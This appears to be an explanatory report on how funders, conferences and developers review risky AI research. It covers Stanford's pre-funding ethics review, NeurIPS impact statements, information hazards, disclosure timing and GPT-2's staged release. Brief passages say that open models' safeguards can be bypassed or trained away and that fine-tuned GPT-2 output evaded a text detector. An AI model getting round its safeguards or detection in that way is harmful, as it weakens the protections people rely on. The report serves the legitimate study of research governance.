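A company's ethics committee reviews only that company's work. Universities also do AI research that could harm people, and companies and universities publish much of their work at the same few conferences. People outside a research team have a good opportunity to influence its work when they decide whether to fund it, and another when they decide whether to publish it. Stanford University has tried reviewing research before funding it, and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading AI conference, has tried reviewing it before publication.

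### What institutional review boards leave out

Under the Common Rule, the US regulation that governs institutional review boards, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Universities generally take this to mean that boards should ignore risks to society, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review*. The restriction has a sensible purpose. Almost any study could eventually contribute to some harm, so a board that could act on such fears could block nearly any study.

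Most AI research never reaches an institutional review board because it studies algorithms rather than people. A team can train a model to interpret satellite images without any board asking whether an authoritarian government could use it for surveillance. When a board does review a project, researchers may consider only the risks the board covers. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, David Magnus, a bioethicist at the university, described a project on wearable robots. The team had planned carefully for the safety of its volunteers but had not considered the privacy problems that might arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

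### Stanford's review before funding

In 2020, Magnus and several colleagues created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover these wider risks. They had no authority over other professors' research, so they formed a partnership with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants. HAI agreed to hold back the money until researchers had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, described how it works:

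1. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, usually a page or more. They describe the main risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design of the project will reduce them.
2. HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two professors read each proposal. One knows the general field and another brings a different perspective, such as philosophy or history. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
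4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It recommends some for funding immediately and sends others back with questions.
5. Researchers answer the questions in writing, often by committing to specific changes. The discussion continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding.

The panel's review usually takes one or two weeks. HAI makes the final decision, so the panel is advisory, but applicants have a strong reason to cooperate because they want the funding.

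Early on, applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely, so the organisers added the second half of the statement, which asks what the team would do about those risks.

Researchers on one of the larger projects planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers. It also worried that an AI rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups of students, and work with experts on fairness in education.

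Another team passed review with a weaker promise. It wanted to detect stress at work with a sensor that employers could also use to spy on staff. After discussion, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper they published. This might persuade other engineers to copy the protections, but it wouldn't stop a company from building a version without them.

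### What the first year changed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" proposals, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version published in the journal PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the second figure, which is imprecise because there were so few respondents.

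Interviews with 16 of the researchers clarify what "influenced" meant. Four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One team, which had planned to study well-being in buildings, was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six others had barely started but expected the review to affect their work. Five saw no effect. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so even a review before funding can come too late.

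These results are encouraging but not strong evidence that the research became safer. The people who designed the review also evaluated it, they had no comparison group, and some applicants had chosen this grant because it included an ethics review. The survey also left out the large projects, which the panel had questioned most. The panel raised new risks for 26 of the 35 seed proposals, a result that depends less on the researchers' opinions. Many teams had evidently missed something that an outsider could see, though some of the new risks may not have been important.

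By November 2024, the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024). It had identified bias as a risk in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use the same algorithm to design poisons. The researchers offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. When the panel encouraged them to do more, they consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then began developing its own framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

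The founders hoped other universities and companies would adopt the process, but their 2024 account describes only HAI's grants and doesn't name an adopter outside Stanford. Some large public funders already had their own ethics checks. Applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme completed an ethics checklist, and at least two outside experts examined the proposals that needed screening, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. UIDP reports that reviewers for the UK's main public research funder can reject a proposal because of how it handles ethical issues.

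The United States may introduce similar reviews. According to AERA (2024), an association of education researchers, a 2022 law required the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American research, to consider ethical and social issues when it judges proposals, and the NSF asked for advice on this in 2024. The Stanford group suggested adding one or two reviewers to the NSF's existing panels, which would probably take less time than creating separate panels.

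### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) pointed out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the instructions were confusing. NeurIPS told authors on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but warned on another that it could reject papers on ethical grounds.

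NeurIPS also let its ordinary reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. It sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors rewrite the statement or remove a problematic dataset (*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021)). The conference published about 1,900 papers that year, so the ethics advisers directly affected very few of them.

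*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In 10% of papers, the authors effectively declined to write one, often because they considered their work too theoretical. Authors used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones (4.6 against 3.6 per statement), although counting words is a crude way to measure balance. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found that some authors left out harms. Others discussed only technical benefits, such as faster training, without saying how these would affect anyone.

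Authors had little reason to write a thoughtful statement, since it took time and rarely helped a paper get accepted. In a small survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, most authors had spent less than two hours on theirs, and almost half had spent less than one. A few took the task much more seriously. OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, with detailed sections on misuse, fairness and energy use. Even in theoretical research, where authors could write that the requirement didn't apply, three-quarters wrote something more.

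In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors had to answer questions about responsible research, including whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The questions gave authors clearer guidance, but any discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit and left less space for technical material. It could also appear anywhere in the paper, which made it harder to find and study.

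The conference expanded its ethics review the same year and published a code of ethics in 2023. Reviewers flagged 502 papers that year, or 3.77% of submissions, according to NeurIPS (2023).

The checklist is still compulsory in 2026, and NeurIPS rejects any paper without one before reviewers read it. Some papers also go to ethics reviewers, whose names the authors don't see. NeurIPS (2026) explained in its call for these reviewers that it does not publicly label the papers they examine, and that authors may choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This protects researchers from public suspicion over concerns that may be mistaken, but it also usually prevents outsiders from learning what the reviewers objected to or whether the authors fixed it.

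### Why review at submission comes late

By the time researchers submit a paper, they have normally chosen the problem, collected the data and run most of the experiments. Many have also put the paper online. One group could analyse 35 of the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements before the conference published its papers, because the authors had already posted those papers elsewhere. If a conference rejects a paper that is already online, anyone can still read the method. Partnership on AI notes that some AI research bypasses peer review entirely.

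*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ethics flags change research after a rejection. The researchers studied ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it makes all submissions and reviews public. Reviewers there flagged 2,498 submissions between 2022 and 2026, and 1,857 of these were later rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found new versions of 446 of the rejected or withdrawn papers and compared each with the original.

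In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they wrote about it, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. Only 76 papers (17%) had relevant changes to the research methods or to procedures such as consent and data access.

The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the original concern, so new reviewers at the next conference could easily miss it.

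The 83% without substantive changes is not a failure rate for ethics review as a whole, because the study doesn't cover accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to get in. It would also miss any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and some flags were probably mistaken. On the other hand, some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. The study does show that reviewers have little lasting influence on authors who can take their paper elsewhere.

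Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check what happened. This would take little effort, although it relies on authors being honest and conferences cooperating. They also suggest an ethics submission before researchers write the full paper. That would bring conferences closer to Stanford's approach, but researchers often don't know where they will publish when they start a project.

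### Evidence for claims that a model is safe

Unlike funders, conferences can examine finished results. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that NeurIPS should do so when authors claim that a very capable AI model is safe enough to release, has adequate safeguards or falls below some threshold of danger. Governments and customers may rely on such claims, yet developers often share less evidence for them than academics share for a routine result in image recognition. For example, a company might report that its model doesn't give people significant help with biological weapons, without publishing the test or saying what counts as significant.

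Under the proposal, authors would list every such claim and state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. They would then choose one of three levels of disclosure, and reviewers could challenge the choice.

| Level | When it applies | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not add a material risk | Everyone, in enough detail to repeat the test | Whatever the results support |
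| Controlled | Public release would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary | A strong claim with stated limits |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside the developer | Background information only, which cannot justify releasing the model |

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of an imaginary paper about training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model's refusal rate on a public set of questions rises from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The imaginary researchers also claim that the model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret questions, which they show only to the review panel. They report no increase in incidents during 90 days of use but can't share the records. They may mention this last result, but they can't use it to argue that the model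 is safe to release.

NeurIPS would start by adding questions to its checklist. In the second year, it would test a confidential panel on at most five papers. The panel's five to seven members would come from universities and government AI safety institutes. In the third year, papers would carry labels showing their level of disclosure, and authors who broke the rules could face penalties, including rejection.

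The main objection is that the most important safety tests are too dangerous to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could itself help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a few trusted experts can examine the material without making it public, as medical ethics boards do with patient records. If even that is too risky, those reporting the test must make a weaker claim. This is a good answer, because a test that is too dangerous to publish can still be too poorly documented for others to trust. But confidential documents can leak, and many of the few qualified experts have ties to the companies. The proposal would exclude anyone who had worked with the developer in the previous five years, which would make suitable reviewers even harder to find.

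The worry that companies will simply publish elsewhere is harder to answer. Anthropic, for example, described the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model in its own reports and redacted important sections. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies want the credibility of peer review and that a refusal to share evidence is itself informative. But a company doesn't need a conference paper to release a model, and NeurIPS has no power over reports that aren't submitted to it. The proposal would therefore do more to improve the scientific literature than to control releases, unless regulators adopted similar standards.

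### Funding or publication

| | Review before funding at Stanford | Review before publication at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Researchers can still change most of their plans, but some risks are hard to foresee | Reviewers can see the results, but the work is finished and may already be online |
| Leverage | Researchers receive no money until they complete the review | Authors need acceptance, but can submit a rejected paper elsewhere |
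| Cost | At least two professors read every proposal | Every author completes a checklist, and ethics reviewers read only selected papers |
| Company research | Only projects that apply for the grant | Only papers that companies choose to submit |

Review before funding seems better at changing research, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. Stanford's first 41 proposals required at least 82 readings. NeurIPS received about 13,300 submissions in 2023, judging by its figures for flagged papers, so giving each one two ethics readers would have required more than 26,000 readings. Magnus called scale the biggest challenge for Stanford's process. A large funder would probably have to screen proposals quickly and send only some of them to experts, as some European funders do.

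Conferences reach far more company research than university grant programmes do. At NeurIPS in 2020, 735 of the 1,898 published papers (39%) had at least one author from a company. A university grant programme will miss most of this work, because a company that pays for its own research has no reason to apply.

A company could still copy the most useful part of Stanford's process, which is to withhold something researchers need until they have dealt with the risks. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a review to hiring staff or interns. For the largest AI models, computing time might work better, since no team can train one without it. The ethics committee would then see the project before training began, when changing the plan would cost much less than delaying a finished product.

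## Deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish

An early review can change a project's design, but nobody knows yet exactly what the researchers will find, so someone still has to decide whether to publish the result. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, because the benefits of sharing information may far outweigh the harm.

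Five questions can help an organisation find the exceptions:

1. What could someone do with the result?
2. How much does it add to what people can already do?
3. Does it help attackers or defenders more?
4. How soon will others find it?
5. What would silence cost?

Asking the questions in this order makes sense because most research can be cleared for publication early. A slightly faster way to sort holiday photos gives nobody a new means of doing serious harm, so its inventors can publish after the first question. The later questions require more expertise, and their answers are less certain.

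### What someone could do with the result

The claim that criminals could misuse a result is too vague to judge. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which studies AI models whose weights anyone can download, recommends naming the particular misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who might try, including what resources they have. Resources matter because a government's hackers would need very different things from a paper than a teenager with a laptop would.

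It also matters which part of the result is dangerous. Bostrom calls it a data hazard when the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous by itself, because a capable reader can work out the rest. Learning that a nuclear bomb is possible would help a country decide to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts would be most useful to an attacker. Researchers can often remove a data hazard by leaving out the details, but that does little to contain a dangerous idea. Clumsy secrecy can even attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

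AI research raises a further problem because researchers often upload the trained model itself, as well as describing it in a paper, so that others can check how well it works. People who have never read the paper can then use the model. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane writes that such systems travel with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge when they are also machines.

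### What it adds to what people can already do

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. A chatbot that accurately describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia, but it may add a lot if it can also correct a user's mistakes in the laboratory.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed all the steps. The studies may still have reached the right conclusions, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

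The same steps led to opposite conclusions about two kinds of misuse. The added risk from fake sexual images of real people was considerable. Making them with Photoshop took skill, but once someone had adapted an open model for the purpose, beginners could use it to target a particular person. Many of these models could run on a phone, so withdrawing them was unrealistic. The added risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had similar tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

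The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so anyone who relies on that conclusion today should repeat the analysis. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns more generally that a comparison made on the day of release can't show how much harm a model will do later. Users may bypass the model's safeguards or train them away, and a model that reasons well then becomes more useful for harm.

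Marginal risk can also mislead when progress comes in small steps. Suppose one team can copy a voice from ten minutes of speech, the next needs one minute, and a third needs five seconds. Each can truthfully say it added little to the previous paper. But the third method works on a voicemail greeting, so criminals can now copy almost anyone's voice. Partnership on AI similarly notes that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point. A reviewer should therefore compare a result with what people could do a few years ago as well as with last month's best paper.

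Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what the researchers share. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost found it themselves. Code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who can't afford to train the model. So an organisation may be able to publish the insight safely but have good reason to withhold the weights.

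### Whether it helps attackers or defenders more

Publishing a result may help attackers but help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe call the comparison between these two effects the offence-defence balance of knowledge. It depends partly on whether each side would have learned the same thing anyway and whether it can use what it learns. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good solution exists, how many more people will look for one after publication, and how easily that solution can be spread.

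Disclosing a software flaw usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives limited protection.

Physical systems are harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. No update could fix the locks, so owners would have had to replace them by hand. In extreme cases, knowledge is almost useless for defence. Plans for a uranium centrifuge would help a country build a nuclear weapon but wouldn't help its neighbour defend against one.

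Many AI capabilities are more like the master key than the software flaw, because they exploit ordinary human habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals relied on people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to give up. It is also unclear whom the inventors of such a method should warn. Partnership on AI points out that a company such as Microsoft or Apple is usually responsible for a software flaw, but nobody is responsible for making people better at spotting fake videos.

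Software that detects AI-made speech or text could help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. A telephone company using it might have to monitor every call and would sometimes flag real people as fake. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would, on balance, make misuse worse for a significant fraction of AI research, and that this would happen more often than in computer security.

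Their argument is weaker for AI that finds software flaws. Defenders can run the same model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds, so the outcome depends on how quickly they can fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repairs as a queue. If AI finds flaws faster than an organisation can fix them, the queue grows, staff become worse at picking out the urgent ones, and attackers have longer to exploit those left unfixed. A tool that would help defenders in a well-staffed bank might therefore help attackers against a small hospital.

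### How soon others will find it

Keeping a result secret achieves little if attackers are about to discover it themselves. The best evidence that they are is often that someone else already has, as when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026. If two friendly laboratories can find something within months of each other, a hostile one may soon find it too.

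Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the common argument that they might as well publish because another team soon will, and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten teams could each publish something dangerous because they expect the other nine to do so. This is a good rule for a community setting its norms. But if a team knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, holding back its own will give defenders only one more week, and the team would do better to contact the rival.

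The following example is invented. A researcher finds a flaw in a widely used system. Attackers will find it on their own in six months, and repair takes nine months once defenders know about it. Exposure is the time during which attackers can use the flaw because the repair is not finished:

exposure = month when repair ends − month when attackers learn the method

| Choice | Attackers learn the method | Repair ends | Exposure |
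|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything today | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Say nothing | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 months |
| Warn defenders without giving the method | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Give the same warning, but it helps attackers find the method sooner | Month 2 | Month 9 | 7 months |

Silence is no better than full publication here, because defenders don't start the repair until the attacks begin in month 6. They may start even later, since victims often don't notice an attack at once. The warning works much better because it gives defenders a six-month head start. In the last row, the warning reveals enough for attackers to find the flaw in two months, so most of the benefit disappears.

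Silence looks better if attackers might never find the flaw. If there is only a 50% chance that they will, silence leaves 4.5 months of exposure on average, which is less than the 7 months that follow a careless warning. The two are equal when the chance is about 78%:

7 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.78

A warning that reveals nothing useful to attackers is better than silence, however likely they are to find the flaw themselves. If they do find it, the warning shortens the time people are exposed, and if they don't, it does no harm.

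Repair time matters just as much. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, examined 1,417 reports that a disclosure programme had passed to software companies. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release of a repair was between 96 and 119 days. If the repair in the example took four months, the careful warning would leave no exposure, while full publication would leave four months of it. This helps explain why security researchers normally warn the software's owner first and publish later. However, a company can release a repair long before all its customers install it.

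The example also leaves out three things that could change the decision.

- **Attackers' skill.** After full publication, thousands of people may be able to use the method. After silence, perhaps only one skilled group can. Nine months of exposure would then do far more damage in the first case, although the table treats them as equal.
- **Flaws that nobody can repair.** If there is no repair, the exposure never ends and a warning gives defenders little to work on. Silence at least delays the harm by six months, so the case for withholding is stronger.
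- **Outside checking.** The researcher may have misunderstood the flaw, or the repair may not work. Other experts could discover this, but only if they can see the method. A warning without evidence may also fail to persuade anyone to spend nine months on repairs.

### What silence would cost

Estimates of misuse leave out most of the benefits of publication. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately considered only security, so their analysis does not cover new medicines, economic growth or faster science. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) lists the benefits lost by withholding research among the factors to weigh, along with who might suffer harm, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it.

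Secrecy can also make an AI system less safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom observed that developers get plenty of feedback about whether a system works, but much less about whether it is safe. They can therefore fool themselves more easily about safety, and outsiders are especially useful for correcting such mistakes. Bostrom concluded that sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He was less sure about sharing code and scientific ideas, because this could make the race to build advanced AI so close that the leading developer could not slow down for safety without being overtaken. Publishing a result can therefore be dangerous even if criminals have no use for it.

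*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measured how people can influence the sources that AI search engines cite by posting material online. The paper acknowledged that manipulators could use its findings but gave three reasons to publish: companies already sold such services, defenders would learn more than manipulators, and withholding the findings would leave search engine operators without evidence of how serious the problem was. It left out the templates for generating the posts.

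This seems a sensible compromise, because the search companies can act on the measurements without the templates. But the first reason is weaker than it looks, because a service can exist without its sellers knowing which websites work best, and the study measured that. The researchers also had an interest in publishing their work, which is a good reason to let somebody else check the answers.

### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

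In 2021, a Partnership on AI white paper made two recommendations for each of three groups on how to make such questions a normal part of research.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report what the work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing it used |
| | 2. Make it normal to discuss consequences, for example in seminars and with people from other fields |
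| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences earlier, including when a team is still choosing its project |
| | 4. Praise researchers who identify possible harms |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers judge how carefully authors considered the consequences |
| | 6. Create a separate process, with experts from several fields, to decide how to handle risky papers |

The list includes computing partly because it shows what an attacker would need to copy the work. A method that needs only a laptop is available to far more people than one that needs a data centre. The paper also suggests that the discussion of consequences should be longer when the contribution is larger, so that minor papers can refer to earlier work instead of repeating general warnings. But authors can avoid the extra work by understating their contribution.

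The last two recommendations divide the work between ordinary reviewers and a separate group. Ordinary reviewers should judge only whether a paper discusses its risks thoroughly, because authors would learn to describe fewer risks if reviewers rejected papers over the risks described. The separate group should judge the danger itself and look for a way to publish at least part of the paper. A frank discussion of misuse may also give criminals ideas, so Partnership on AI suggests that reviewers could read the full version while the public sees an edited one.

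Four years later, researchers were still much better at describing risks than at reducing them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, where the potential for misuse is obvious. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but 77% of those 31 included no concrete countermeasure. Some teams may have kept their code private for safety without saying so, since 43% of all 54 papers came without code. Still, researchers will probably do little more than discuss harms if that is all a conference asks for.

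Several groups could make the final decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that the lead researcher decide with a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. Partnership on AI suggested considering a national body like the one that advises the US government on dangerous biology. But it noted that the US body once recommended removing parts of a study, then changed its mind after seeing a revised version, so nobody learned whether the researchers would have followed the original advice.

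### The case for openness and the case for restraint

People who favour openness can accept that information is sometimes dangerous and still argue that secrecy usually does more harm, because those who control the information make mistakes that nobody else can see. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. Each exception to openness also makes the next one easier to justify, until researchers no longer expect one another to publish inconvenient findings. Openness also spreads power. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, in remarks collected by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that a few companies' closed systems would soon control most of what people read online. He considered this far more dangerous than "any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open models.

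One argument for restraint is that publication is irreversible. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, one mistake could outweigh the benefits of thousands of harmless papers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that AI systems that do research themselves could produce dangerous knowledge much faster than people can prepare for it. It suggests that only trusted institutions should use such systems on sensitive subjects, through a service that checks each institution's identity and records what it does.

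Restricting publication requires evidence that a particular result could cause severe harm. The fact that publication can't be undone isn't enough, because that is true of every paper, and Crootof points out that a strict rule of caution would block a great deal of useful research. But the argument for openness assumes that defenders can use what they learn, so where no defence exists, disclosing a danger mostly helps people who want to cause harm.

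The disagreement is therefore largely about the facts of each result: how bad the worst realistic misuse would be, how many more people could attempt it after publication, how soon they would manage it without publication, and whether defenders can finish a repair first. The organisation should normally publish if the harm is modest or a repair is quick, but it should withhold at least the method if the harm could be catastrophic and no repair is in sight, even if attackers might eventually find it.

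Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme was an easy case by these standards, because cryptographers could check the attack before anyone relied on the scheme. If banks and browsers had already been using HAWK, publishing the paper would have given attackers a method while defenders were still replacing the software.

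## Releasing a model in stages: from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

The developer of a trained AI model can't foresee all of its thousands of possible uses, whereas an attack on a cipher has one obvious use. In a staged release, the developer first releases a smaller or weaker version, watches what people do with it, and then decides whether to release a stronger one. OpenAI made the method famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it.

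### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI also made three smaller versions, which generally wrote less coherent text.

| 2019 | Model released | Released with it | Models still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text | Three |
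| May | 355 million | A large collection of text written by all four models | Two |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models privately | One |
| November | 1.5 billion | Software for detecting GPT-2's writing | None |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.)

The process was less orderly than it looks in the table. In February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse. The company promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. In May, it adopted the term "staged release", a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its original position.

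In May, OpenAI also listed what it had considered before releasing the second model, including how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might build something similar, any signs of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. But it did not say how much misuse would make it stop. An organisation that copies the method should set this limit before the first stage, because it will be under pressure to continue once it has promised a series of releases.

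### Looking for misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) divides potential abusers into people with few skills, programmers who could build something like a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation or hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but very few plans and no sign that anyone was sharing malicious code. Most of the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

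Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state hackers are unlikely to discuss their plans on a public forum, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. So when OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", it mainly meant that amateurs and small-scale spammers had made little progress.

OpenAI's staff thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the forum discussion, which had died down by mid-May. If they were right, the warning about GPT-2 gave some people the idea of misusing it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

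OpenAI also let four research institutions study the larger models before it released them. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect text the models generated. Cornell University tested whether readers believed that text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models.

### Whether readers believed the text

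Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain first tested news stories that a person had picked from GPT-2's output, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found such stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

They then repeated the test without a person choosing the best stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

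- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away, though one objected that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

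OpenAI became more willing to release the full model because it seemed only slightly more convincing than the one already public. This is an argument from marginal risk, and here too, small increases in risk add up. The average credibility score rose by 0.84 between the smallest and largest models tested, but OpenAI had to justify only the last 0.19. Averages also hide the most convincing stories, which matter most to a propagandist who can discard the rest. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next largest model. Since every story began with the same sentence, the study provides little evidence about other subjects.

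### Whether software could detect it

OpenAI built a detector that correctly classified about 95% of texts in a test where half came from the full GPT-2 model and half from people. But OpenAI thought a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful in practice.

For example, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine posts.

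| Accuracy | Machine-written posts it catches | Human posts it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 |

With 95% accuracy, about five of every six posts the detector flags come from real people. OpenAI therefore recommended combining the detector with human judgement and other clues, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It also admitted that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

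The Middlebury researchers made detection harder by training GPT-2 further on extremist writing. Each of their four versions, trained on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist texts, quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources. In a small test, an existing detector called GROVER missed most of their output. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account would give an investigator good reason to look more closely.

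### Objections to withholding GPT-2

Some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision was a sensible precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review.

One criticism was that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Wikipedia's *GPT-2* describes an open letter in The Gradient, an online AI magazine, that compared the model to Photoshop, which lets anyone fake a picture but has not destroyed society. In February, OpenAI had little evidence beyond the model's writing. About half of the model's samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI had anticipated this complaint, calling the decision an experiment and admitting that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It wanted AI researchers to practise making such decisions before the risks grew.

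The critics were right about GPT-2 itself. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz called the model harmless but the original concern "highly reasonable". A developer needs less evidence to wait a few months than to withhold a model permanently, as long as it uses the time to find out whether the danger is real, as OpenAI did.

This work is also the best answer to the charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity, since a stunt would not have needed four research partners and months of monitoring. OpenAI did get publicity, though, and in November The Next Web still emphasized the danger in its headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

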